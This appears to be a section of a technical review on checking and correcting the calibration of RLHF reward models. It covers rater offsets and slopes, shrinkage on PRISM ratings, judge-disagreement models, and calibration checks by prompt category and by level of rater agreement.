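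*P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) proposes two p-values that avoid using the data twice and don't require splitting them. One, the partial posterior predictive p-value, removes the information in the test statistic from the posterior before simulating. In the example with four measurements, the large sample mean would then no longer inflate the fitted standard deviation. The method requires calculating the probability of the test statistic under each set of parameters, which is hard for a large network, so held-out data are more practical for reward models.

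### Replacing the posterior of a reward model

None of the ranking studies above tested a language reward model. Their models had a few scores for each type of person, and drawing from the posterior was routine. Mattos and Ramos's software does this for Bradley–Terry models with a fixed list of items, so it would suit a leaderboard of chatbots. A reward model may have billions of parameters, which rules out ordinary posterior sampling, so any check has to use an incomplete substitute.

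Plain simulation treats the fitted probabilities as exact and draws every choice from them. A 2012 CBMS-MUM lecture calls this approach simple and intuitively appealing, but criticises it for ignoring uncertainty in the estimates and using the data twice. Held-out data solve only the second problem. Mollica and Tardella used the approach for ranking models, with 1,000 simulated datasets per test. When the model was correct, their tests rejected it less than 5% of the time.

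Ignoring uncertainty matters less if the model's errors are unrelated from pair to pair. If the true probabilities are scattered independently around a prediction of 80%, each choice still goes to the favourite 80% of the time, and the expected spread between raters is still 0.057. Shared errors, such as the earlier one on coding questions, are more serious. For example, the model might be 10 points too high on all coding pairs and 10 points too low on all others. If half the raters then judge only coding pairs and the rest judge none, the raters' mean residuals will have a spread of about 0.1 in addition to the spread from chance.

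We can train an ensemble of reward models with different random seeds or different samples of the data, and pick one at random in each round of the simulation. If the models' predictions differ on coding pairs, the simulated choices will include some of that shared error. We should measure both real and simulated residuals from the ensemble's average prediction. Suppose that average is 80% on coding pairs, and each model's predictions on those pairs shift together from it, with a standard deviation of 5 points across models. The mean residual of a rater who judges 50 coding pairs then has a standard deviation of about 0.075 across simulations, compared with 0.057 without the shared shift.

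Differences between an ensemble's members don't reflect errors they all share, such as those inherited from the language model they started from. Five models provide only five draws of the parameters, however many choices we simulate from each. If we resample the data to train them, we should resample whole raters, because resampling single choices would understate how much the model depends on which raters took part.

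**A Laplace approximation.** This method replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the fitted parameters. It is easiest to apply to the last layer alone, where the score difference in pair i is a weighted sum of xᵢ, the difference between the two responses' features. The covariance matrix of the weights is

(λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where pᵢ is the predicted probability, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the prior, which acts as a penalty on large weights. Directions in which the training pairs differ a lot have little uncertainty, and directions they rarely explore have more. If the resulting standard deviation of a score difference is 0.3, a prediction of 80% ranges from about 75% to 84% within one standard deviation.

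The last-layer version treats the features as known, so it leaves out uncertainty about what the network learned in earlier layers. It also omits other sets of weights that would fit the data about as well. The formula counts 50 choices by one rater as 50 independent pieces of evidence, so it will be too confident if raters have strong personal tastes.

A failed check can therefore reflect a poor approximation as well as a poor model. Sailynoja (2026) warns that even correctly programmed methods can give badly biased results for some posteriors, and reviews simulation-based calibration, a way to test them. We draw parameters from the prior, simulate data from them, run the approximation on those data, and record the rank of each true parameter among the approximate draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common. For a reward model, we could do this for the last layer alone,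 keeping the features fixed so that each repetition is only a logistic regression.

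## Differences between raters

A posterior predictive check can show that raters differ by more than chance would explain, but not how they differ. Some raters give everything a higher rating than others do (an offset). Some choose more decisively or more hesitantly (a slope). Some like a feature that others dislike (a different taste), and some click at random. The table shows how often such raters would pick the response that a pooled model scores higher, when the model gives that response a 60% or a 90% chance of being chosen. For the rater who likes long responses, we add 1 to the score of the longer response in each pair.

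| Rater | 60% favourite, longer | 60% favourite, shorter | 90% favourite, longer | 90% favourite, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates everything 20 points higher | 60% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Decisive (slope of 2) | 69% | 69% | 99% | 99% |
| Hesitant (slope of 0.5) | 55% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| Likes long responses | 80% | 36% | 96% | 77% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The generous rater's choices match the predictions exactly. For the decisive and hesitant raters, the gap between choices and predictions is the same size whether the favourite is longer or shorter, so a calibration slope describes each of them fully. A rater who chooses at random has a slope of zero. For the rater who likes long responses, the direction of the gap depends on which response is longer, and the length-oriented residuals described earlier would detect this.

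### Offsets cancel in comparisons

Suppose a rater's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, follow a straight line in the reward model's score r:

rating of A = α × r(A) + β + error

Here β is the rater's offset, and α is the number of rating points the rater adds for each unit of reward. If the same rater compares A with B and picks whichever they would rate higher, only the difference matters:

rating of A − rating of B = α × (r(A) − r(B)) + difference in errors

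The offset β has dropped out, so no number of choices can reveal it. If the difference in errors follows a logistic distribution with scale b, the choice probability is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α/b) × (r(A) − r(B))))

Andrich (1978), in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, noted the same contrast. The analyst has to eliminate the person's parameter statistically when people respond to items one at a time, but in paired comparisons the experimental design eliminates it.

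*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends analyzing ratings with the many-facet Rasch model, which includes a severity term for each rater. Without that term, a chatbot could outrank a better one just because its rater was lenient. The paper also notes that comparisons don't record absolute quality, since a rater who prefers A to B may think both are bad.

Offsets can be very large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had 11 language models grade essays. The models' average scores differed by up to 219 points on one set of essays, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlations, like comparisons, don't change when an offset is added to all of a rater's scores.

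A rater's offset cancels only if the same rater judges both responses and applies the same offset to each. The first condition fails if a developer builds preference pairs from ratings by different people. If a strict rater gave A 60 and a lenient one gave B 75, the preference for B may reflect only the difference in strictness. The second can fail if severity varies with quality, as the models' severity did in the essay study. A rater who is 10 points harsher on weak responses but not on strong ones widens the gap between them, which changes the slope.

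### What a slope can hide

The calibration slope for a rater's choices is α/b, so it doesn't depend on how much of the rating scale the rater uses. A rater who uses the whole scale might have α = 10 and b = 10, while one who stays near the middle might have α = 5 and b = 5. If one response scores one unit higher than another, both raters would prefer it 73% of the time. A rater with α = 10 and b = 20 would prefer it 62% of the time.

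*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates hesitant raters by dividing every score difference by a temperature, so very high temperatures make their choices random. Real carelessness may look different. A careless rater who clicks at random on a fifth of pairs, and otherwise follows the model, picks a 95% favourite 86% of the time, as does a hesitant but attentive rater with a slope of 0.62. The careless rater picks a 99% favourite only 89% of the time, compared with about 94% for the hesitant one. Telling them apart therefore takes many choices on pairs with confident predictions.

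Slopes can also be negative. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the slope vary with the rater's context and interprets values of zero or below as non-expert or adversarial behaviour. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reviews methods that estimate the slopes and scores together. One of them, Crowd-BT, can detect raters whose choices are systematically reversed and correct for them. But we can't tell from the data alone which raters are reversed, because changing the sign of every slope and every score leaves all the predictions the same. In practice we have to assume that most raters are not reversed.

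That assumption is reasonable when a few people have misread the instructions and are clicking on the worse response, but harmful when a minority has a real preference. In the earlier example, the 30% of raters who usually pick the shorter response had a slope of −1.4. Reversing their votes would record them as preferring longer responses.

A rater's taste can also make their choices look hesitant. Suppose the rater who likes long responses judges equal numbers of the four kinds of pair in the table. Their calibration slope is 0.84, which suggests slightly hesitant choices. If their taste for length were three times as strong, the slope would fall to 0.28. Their choices would then look close to random, even though anyone who knew which response was longer could predict them well. A low slope is therefore weak evidence of carelessness until we have looked for features that explain the residuals.

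### Individual rating lines in PRISM

In *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), Arnav Raj estimates α and β for individual raters. The data come from PRISM, in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses on a scale from 0 to 100. Raj first trained a pooled reward model on preference pairs from PRISM. The model predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data with 64% accuracy. Raj then fitted a straight line for each of 1,394 raters, relating the model's scores to that person's ratings.

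These raters supplied between 6 and 144 ratings each, so some of the lines rest on very little data. Shrinkage pulls each estimate towards the mean for all raters:

shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × mean

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Raj estimates τ² by subtracting the average V from the variance of the raw estimates.

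For offsets, τ² was 115.7, a standard deviation of about 11 rating points between people. Individual ratings scattered around the shared line with a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so V is about 23.5²/n for a rater with n ratings. With six ratings, V is 92 and ω is 0.56, so an offset shrinks from 20 points above the mean to 11. With 100 ratings, it shrinks only to 19.

Raj compared several ways of predicting held-out ratings with a single line shared by everybody.

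| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Separate line for each rater, no shrinkage | 7.02% |
| Shrunk slopes, shared offset | 0.74% |
| Shrunk offsets, shared slope | 7.46% |
| Shrunk slopes and offsets | 8.58% |

The full method reduced the root-mean-square error from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The improvement is reliable (the 95% interval for the reduction is 7.59% to 9.42%), but ratings remain hard to predict. When Raj held out whole conversations, the reduction fell to 5.88%, so some of the original gain came from using a person's ratings in a conversation to predict their other ratings in the same one. On this stricter test, a rival method called P-GenRM, which sorts people into learned prototypes, reduced the error by 8.13%.

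With no ratings from a rater, shrinkage gives the same result as the shared line. With around three ratings it does worse than the shared line, and from five onwards it does better. Separate lines without shrinkage need 20 ratings to match the shared line. Raj therefore advises using the shared line until a rater has supplied at least five ratings.

The method made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Some of these cases are probably due to chance, since error estimates are noisy for raters with few ratings. But shrinkage also predictably makes predictions worse for unusual raters with few ratings, because it treats much of what makes them unusual as noise. Raj recommends a separate audit of minority raters where extreme views matter for policy.

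Pairwise accuracy was 68.34% both with and without the individual lines. Raj proves that the lines can't change accuracy if every shrunk slope is positive, because a rising line preserves order. One rater's shrunk slope was slightly negative (−0.33), but this didn't affect the measured accuracy. The accuracy is higher than the earlier 64%, probably because most of these raters had also supplied training data for the reward model.

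### Rating scales or preferences?

The table suggests that most of the gain comes from accounting for how people use the rating scale. Shrinking the offsets alone achieved a gain of 7.46%, out of the total 8.58%, and offsets still helped when Raj shuffled the reward scores, which removes all information about the responses. Knowing that someone rates generously helps us predict their next rating but not which of two responses they will choose.

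Results on other datasets mostly fit this reading. On PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful chatbot responses were, the error fell by 9.66%, although nobody was expressing a preference. On MultiPref, whose raters compare two responses, the error fell by only 0.47%. The formula used to forecast the gain had predicted 17.96%, after being accurate to within 0.2 points on four rating datasets. Raj attributes the miss to MultiPref's five-point answers, which violate the method's assumption of normally distributed data. We would also expect a small gain if comparisons contain little offset to correct. It is harder to explain why shrinking only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse on PluriHarms. This result shows that the two corrections don't always separate as neatly as they do on PRISM.

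Raj also reports that log loss on held-out preference pairs fell by 5.7% on average. The median change was near zero, so a small number of pairs produced the gain. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of raters with atypical offsets. But the offset cancels when both responses are on the same rater's line, so the direct cause must be the slopes.

A change in slope would produce this pattern. Halving a rater's slope turns a 98% prediction into 87.5%. If the rater rejects the response the model favours, the log loss on that pair falls from 3.91 to 2.08. If they pick it, the loss rises only from 0.02 to 0.13. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average loss, especially if differences in rating points enter the logistic formula directly, where a 10-point gap becomes a probability of 99.995%.

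Raters with atypical offsets may still be the ones who benefit. A rater who averages 95 has little room to rate good responses higher, and one who averages 5 has little room to rate bad responses lower, so both may have unusually flat lines. The correlation of 0.09 between offsets and slopes does not rule this out, because flat lines at both ends of the scale would also produce a correlation near zero. Plotting slopes against offsets would test this explanation.

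Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected scores and trained new chatbots on them, which raised accuracy on held-out people by 8.8 points for one base model and 12.9 for another. This seems to contradict the proof about accuracy, but the improvement may come from relabelling itself. A correction with a positive slope doesn't change which response in a pair scores higher, so the uncorrected scores would have produced the same labels, unless the labels also include the size of the gap.

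Even a perfect model of someone's ratings might not predict their choices. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that people sometimes gave one response the higher rating but chose the other when comparing them. They explained their choices mainly by differences between the responses, for instance that one sounded "a bit unnatural", and their ratings mostly by what was good about each response separately. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for collecting ratings as well as choices, because a binary choice discards fine distinctions between people's views. For a calibration check, though, ratings also include each rater's offset, which has to be removed before we can compare preferences.

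### Reversed tastes

Since only one of 1,394 raters had a negative shrunk slope, it is tempting to conclude that almost everyone in PRISM wants the same things. The slope can't support this. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a correctness part with variance 4 and an unrelated length part with variance 1. A rater values correctness exactly as the model does but dislikes length as much as the model rewards it. The least-squares slope of this rater's line is

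α = (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6

compared with 1 for a rater who agrees with the model about both. The slope is positive, although the rater's taste for length is fully reversed. Shrinkage also pulls negative slopes towards a positive mean. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a related criticism of models that describe each rater by a single number, which stays the same in every context.

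Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, add the missing part. For rater k comparing items i and j, their model gives the log-odds of choosing i as

γₖ(μᵢ − μⱼ) + uₖ · (vᵢ − vⱼ)

The consensus scores μ are the raters' average scores, and the sensitivity γₖ measures how strongly rater k responds to differences in them. The vectors u and v describe systematic disagreement, such as a shared liking for certain items. The model constrains v to be uncorrelated with μ so that the disagreement term can't account for differences in sensitivity.

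In their example, a coding expert and two general raters compare three answers to a programming question. All three have a sensitivity of 1.

| Answer | Consensus score | Expert's score | Each general rater's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but terse | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B: polished, with a fatal bug | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| C: incomplete | −1 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

The expert prefers A to B 62% of the time, and the general raters do so 15% of the time. The pooled rate is 31%, so a pooled model ranks B, the buggy answer, first, and more data would only reduce the uncertainty in that ranking. Fitting separate slopes doesn't help because the slopes are equal. The disagreement term recovers the expert's ranking, but the consensus still puts B first because it summarises what the panel prefers, which is not necessarily what is correct.

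Yu and colleagues tested the model on four real datasets. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Dataset | Pooled model | Sensitivity only | Sensitivity and disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| In-house | 61% | 61% | 62% |

All four datasets, including the one derived from Chatbot Arena, used only language models as raters, with 10 to 20 per dataset. The results therefore show that language models have different preferences when they judge other models, but not how much people differ.

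Adding sensitivity alone barely improved accuracy, for much the same reason that accuracy didn't change in PRISM. If all the sensitivities are positive, the model predicts that every rater will prefer the same response in each pair, so accuracy can improve only if the consensus ranking changes. Log loss would be a fairer test of whether sensitivities differ.

Sensitivity also doesn't measure reliability. The judge GLM-4.5-Air had the highest sensitivity but disagreed unusually strongly with the rest of the panel. Llama-4-Scout's votes looked almost random on two datasets, but when the researchers removed GLM-4.5-Air and refitted the model, Llama-4-Scout had moderate sensitivity. A rater's estimated sensitivity thus depends partly on which other raters are on the panel. The method can also fail when a large group of raters is biased. After Yu and colleagues added a biased source with about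 as many votes as the whole original panel, the new Chatbot Arena ranking had a correlation of only 0.17 with the old one.

This model needs a fixed list of items, so a reward model has to represent disagreement between raters as a function of the text instead. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling (LoRe), which learns several reward functions from all raters' choices and gives each rater a personal set of weights on them. A rater's weight would be a slope if there were only one reward function, but having several lets the model represent a rater who agrees with the majority about accuracy and disagrees about length. LoRe needs only a few choices from a new rater, because it keeps the reward functions fixed and estimates only the weights.

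In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) represent each response as a vector and train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reduces the difference between two such vectors to a few active features. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". On the Community Alignment dataset, the researchers used a few of each rater's choices to learn personal weights on subjective features, which improved predictions of that rater's other choices. This improvement is better evidence that raters' tastes differ than the gain on PRISM ratings, because offsets can't affect choices.

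These features are also candidates for the residual tests described earlier. A small average effect is not enough to rule a feature out. In Community Alignment, responses that made their answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances won only about 1 percentage point more often than others. Raters may not care about this feature, or they may have strong opposite preferences that cancel out in the average.

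### Do demographic groups suffice?

Estimating each rater's taste takes data that many collectors don't have. A few demographic labels could substitute for these estimates if they captured most of the variation between raters. Raj tested whether six characteristics of the PRISM raters predicted their slopes or offsets: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. Only gender's effect on the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It explained 1.8% of the variance (η² = 0.018), equivalent to a difference of about 3 rating points between two equally large groups. Offsets cancel when a rater compares two responses, so this difference would not affect those choices.

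Elle (2025) reached a seemingly very different conclusion in *Reward Model Perspectives*: reward models align poorly with several demographic groups. In 2024, Elle ran seven open reward models on questions from OpinionQA, the collection of US surveys mentioned earlier. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to several options. The alignment measure is 1 if these percentages match a group's answers and 0 if they are as far apart as possible.

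The models consistently matched some groups better than others, and the differences were statistically significant (Friedman test statistic 295.7, p < 0.001). They matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and did worse for certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The seven models ranked the groups similarly (average correlation 0.67), but agreement varied from high for income groups (0.91) to almost none for US citizenship (0.05).

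Overall alignment with respondents depended mostly on the reward model, and on PRISM it ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. These figures partly reflect the scale of each model's scores. If one model scores an answer 0.4 above its only alternative and another scores it 2 above, both rank the answers the same way, but the softmax gives that answer 60% and 88%. If the public splits 60 to 40 in favor of that answer, only the model with the smaller gap looks well aligned. Small gaps also produce nearly even percentages, which are closest to those of the most divided groups. This may be one reason groups with extreme political views, whose members probably agree more with each other, ranked poorly.

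The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Raj measures how much of the variation between individuals a group label explains, while Elle compares a model with the combined answers of a whole group. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of an equally large group choose a certain answer. Group membership explains only 1% of the variance in individual answers, yet a model that predicts 55% is right for one group and 10 points too high for the other. Raj's measures cover the use of the rating scale and overall agreement with the reward model, so they could miss a group that differs from others on a single issue. Elle's measures cover opinions given in surveys, not choices between two chatbot responses.

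Demographic labels are therefore worth checking but can't replace data on individuals. Telling an existing reward model who is asking doesn't seem to be enough either. When Elle added a description of a demographic group to the prompt, the match with that group hardly changed, and most models did better without the description. A more direct test of group tastes would compare the groups' average residuals on real choices, with the responses ordered by the value they express.

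## Checks by prompt category, value and level of agreement

Besides grouping choices by the rater's demographics, we can group them by prompt category, such as coding or medical questions, or by how much the raters agreed. Prompt categories are the easiest to interpret, while grouping by agreement can make even a perfect model look badly calibrated.

### Running a check by prompt category

The category should depend on the prompt alone, so the person or language model that assigns it should not see which response won. We take pairs held out from training and calculate the calibration slope and the average residual in each category. We should average the residuals twice, once with the higher-scoring response first and once with the responses ordered by a feature such as length, because a model can have the right overall confidence on legal questions and still overrate long legal answers.

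Suppose 400 held-out pairs have medical prompts. On average, the model gives the response it scores higher a 78% chance of being chosen, but raters choose that response only 70% of the time. The gap of 8 points is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the prompt is part of the model's input, we should first suspect misfit or too little data. Retraining without half of the medical pairs helps separate the two. If the gap grows to 12 points, more medical data would probably shrink it. If it stays at 8, the model may be too simple, or no single set of scores may fit the raters' combined choices.

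If the model is overconfident on medical prompts, we can easily correct this by fitting a separate temperature for them and dividing all their scores by it. As with a single temperature, the scores remain usable for RLHF. A constant added to all the medical scores would cancel in every comparison, so an offset matters only if it applies to just some of the responses.

### Correcting one chatbot's scores

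Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, use an offset of this kind. They found that reward models score some chatbots' responses higher than people's votes justify. One of these chatbots was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model whose own training had used preference data. As a standard they took the Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, which summarise users' votes. The expected win rate of an overrated chatbot O against a reference chatbot R is

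P(O beats R) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of R − Elo of O)/400))

The Elo win-rate formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The researchers add an offset to all of the overrated chatbot's scores, chosen so that the reward model's average predicted win rate equals the Elo win rate. They then relabel the pairs, treating the response with the higher corrected score as the winner, and train the reward model further on the new labels.

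Most of their experiments use one offset for all prompts. In a further test on the reward model Skywork, they had GPT-5 sort the prompts into six categories and fitted an offset for each. They measured the original error as the gap between the predicted and expected win rates, divided by the expected win rate of the chatbot that should win more often.

| Prompt category | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.89 |
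| Other | 0.88 |
| Code | 0.74 |
| Creative writing | 0.54 |
| Following instructions | 0.41 |
| Maths and reasoning | 0.32 |

The divisor is at least 0.5, so the predicted win rate was at least 45 points off on factual questions and at least 16 points off in maths. Using separate offsets raised average accuracy on RM-Bench by 0.9 points more than using a single offset did.

| Correction | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
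|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 95.9 | 69.9 |
| One offset | 72.5 | 62.9 | 54.4 | 95.7 | 71.4 |
| One offset per category | 74.2 | 64.2 | 54.5 | 96.2 | 72.3 |

The correction removes a form of misfit in which the reward model detects a chatbot's style from the text and scores it too highly, especially on factual questions. Elo ratings average over all users, so the correction can't address disagreement among them. It also needs a suitable target for each category. If a chatbot really wins more often on factual questions than in maths, fitting both categories to its overall Elo rating would introduce new errors.

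RM-Bench measures accuracy, so these gains don't show that the corrected model's probabilities are right, and the relabelled data give some reason to doubt that they are. Before the correction, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in winning responses as in losing ones, and afterwards only 0.61 times as often. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as the model relying less on superficial patterns, but an offset on everything a chatbot writes penalises its emojis whether or not people like them. Residuals from human choices, with the response containing more emojis listed first, would show whether the correction went too far.

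### Prompts with several good answers

In an older comparison, *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sorted prompts by whether they have one correct answer or several. They took 25 pairs from each of six datasets and tested a small reward model from the Open Assistant project. They had too few choices per pair to observe how people split, so three people estimated how many out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers averaged the estimates.

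| Type of pair | Pairs | Correlation with estimated shares | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 16 points |
| Several correct answers | 106 | 0.57 | 26 points |
| Responses clearly different | 124 | 0.64 | 24 points |
| Responses are paraphrases | 26 | 0.63 | 18 points |

The model did worse on prompts with several correct answers. Since its input included those prompts, this again suggests misfit. The average error uses the size of the gap between the predicted and estimated shares for each pair, so opposite errors can't cancel. However, the estimated shares come from three people's guesses about a population, which may all be wrong in the same direction.

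Padmakumar and colleagues tried to improve the model by simulating raters. They asked a language model for ten judgements on each training pair and required a larger score difference where the ten agreed. This cut the error on prompts with several correct answers from 26 to 23 points. But the method itself distorts the predicted probabilities. If both the simulated judgements and the real choices split 8 to 2, the training loss is smallest when the model predicts 86%, not 80%.

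### Value groups in HH-RLHF

Parappan and Henao checked calibration on HH-RLHF within seven groups named after values, such as "Justice & Rights" and "Civility & Tolerance". The labels come from *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024). Five researchers labelled 6,501 conversations by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest of the dataset. In a check of 500 of the classifier's labels, 84% were correct.

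The labels mostly describe the topic rather than what raters care about, despite the groups' names. A question about which military branch has the most personnel counts as "Wisdom/Knowledge", and a plan to rob a dentist counts as "Duty/Accountability". Checking calibration by these groups is therefore close to checking it by prompt category.

Parappan and Henao's model, MC-STL, takes the group as an extra input. It turns each response into a vector, adds a learned vector for the group, and passes the sum through a small network to get a score. It then divides the score difference by a learned temperature tₖ for group k:

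P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, k) − r(B, k)) / tₖ))

The temperatures make good calibration within groups likely. Earlier we saw that if training can rescale all the scores, the calibration slope on the training data is exactly 1. Here training can rescale each group's scores separately, so the slope on the training data is exactly 1 within each group too.

In the current version of the paper, a baseline trained on majority labels had an average accuracy of 61% across the groups, with a standard deviation of only 2 points. Its calibration slopes averaged 1.13, with a standard deviation of 0.15. MC-STL's slopes averaged 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the baseline treated the groups almost equally. (These slopes come from a straight line through the points of a reliability diagram, not from logistic regression, but 1 is still the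 ideal.)

An earlier version, which used a larger test set, reported a much greater difference. The table gives averages across groups, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| No value groups | 59% (4) | 0.94 (0.55) |
| Majority labels, no value groups | 56% (5) | 0.94 (0.68) |
| MC-STL | 64% (5) | 1.02 (0.05) |

Both baselines have an average slope near 1, but the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.55 or more across groups, so the predictions were far too confident in some groups and far too cautious in others.

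The spread of 0.15 in the current version is less convincing. "Justice & Rights" accounts for under 2% of conversations, or about 150 of the 8,550 pairs in the dataset's standard test set. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 15 points around 50%, the slope for 150 pairs has a standard error of about 0.26. Chance alone would then produce a spread of roughly 0.14 across the seven groups. A confidence interval for each group would be more informative than a single standard deviation across groups.

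Accuracy also seems to vary between training runs. Only 74 items in the dataset had conflicting annotations, so taking majority labels changed almost nothing, and the two baselines in the table should perform almost identically. Their accuracies still differ by 3 points, which makes MC-STL's 5-point lead over the better baseline look less impressive.

Where the slopes differ, the likely cause is misfit. The prompts in HH-RLHF usually show whether raters were judging helpfulness or harmlessness, so a flexible enough pooled model could have learned the right confidence for each group from the text.

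### Pairs on which raters diverge

A calibrated pooled model should be less confident about pairs that divide people. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two datasets with several raters per pair. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

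The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs to find the causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Other causes included literary taste and refusals to answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not careless rating. The classification required judgement, and the three researchers who did it agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6). But the text contains signs of most of these causes, so a model could learn, for example, that people often disagree when one response is seven times as long as the other.

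Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models had learned this by training some on majority labels and others on every individual label. The next table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher in each test pair.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, individual labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
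| Raters agree | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Raters diverge | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |
| Most raters call it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

The models were less confident about ties, but they favoured one response about as strongly when raters diverged as when they agreed.

These experiments also allow a rough check of pooled calibration. On MultiPref, the model trained on individual labels gave the response it ranked higher a 65% chance on average, and its accuracy on individual choices was also 65%. The model trained on majority labels predicted 76% but was right only 66% of the time. The comparison is rough because there is no natural way to count ties when measuring accuracy, but we would expect training on majority votes to make a model overconfident.

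### Groups defined by the outcome

Comparing pairs on which raters agreed with pairs on which they diverged has a serious flaw, because the raters' choices determine the groups. Suppose that in every pair, each rater has an 80% chance of choosing the same response, and a perfect model predicts 80% every time. Four independent raters will be unanimous in

0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ ≈ 41%

of pairs. The unanimous pairs are no less divisive than the others. Their four raters just happened to agree.

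| Result | Share of pairs | Prediction | Choices for the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 41% | 80% | 99.6% |
| Split | 59% | 80% | 66% |

The perfect model now appears 20 points underconfident on unanimous pairs and 14 points overconfident on split ones. It also gives both groups the same prediction, which is the pattern Zhang and colleagues found. The earlier guarantee of calibration in every group doesn't apply here because it requires choices to be independent of the group given the input.

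Forecasters face the same problem when people judge them only on the extreme events that occurred. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that this can discredit even the best available forecasts, whereas grouping cases by the forecast is harmless. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that judging forecasters this way gives them a reason to exaggerate. Reward models could be affected too. Zhang and colleagues recommend using language models to judge chatbots' answers only on examples where raters largely agree, so that a chatbot doesn't lose marks for a reasonable refusal or a request for clarification. But if we chose reward models by their log loss on such pairs, a model that predicted 99% in the example would score better than the correct one.

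How much this weakens the finding about diverging pairs depends on how much the true rates vary. Suppose the true rate is 95% in half of the pairs and 60% in the other half. Unanimous pairs would then come mostly from the first half, and a perfect model would average 89% on unanimous pairs and 66% on split ones. Predicting nearly the same rate for both groups is a failure if real preferences vary this much, but it is what we should expect if the rates hardly vary.

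Among the MultiPref test pairs, raters agreed on 127 and diverged on 178, so they agreed on 42% of these 305 pairs. A constant preference rate of 80% on every pair would give almost the same figure, so the number of diverging pairs isn't enough to tell whether the rate varies between pairs. The comparison is approximate because some raters called ties.

Zhang and colleagues trained a second type of model, which provides better evidence. It predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. They trained it on the number of raters who reported a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. They measured how well it identified diverging pairs by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random high-agreement pair, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

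| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, individual labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Distribution over scores from 1 to 5 | not tested | 0.65 |

The best model for each dataset improved on Bradley–Terry by about 0.16. If disagreement were all luck, no model could predict it from the text, so some pairs must be more divisive than others, and the Bradley–Terry models didn't use information that was available to them. They do fail to identify divisive pairs, but the earlier table can't show how many, because some of its groupings were due to luck.

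Luck limits the AUROC any model can achieve, so 0.62 may be better than it looks. In the example with rates of 95% and 60%, even a perfect model would reach only 0.83. Part of the gain may come from the richer labels, because the Bradley–Terry models weren't trained on how strong each preference was. We can't tell from a high predicted variance whether raters have firm opposing tastes or are all undecided.

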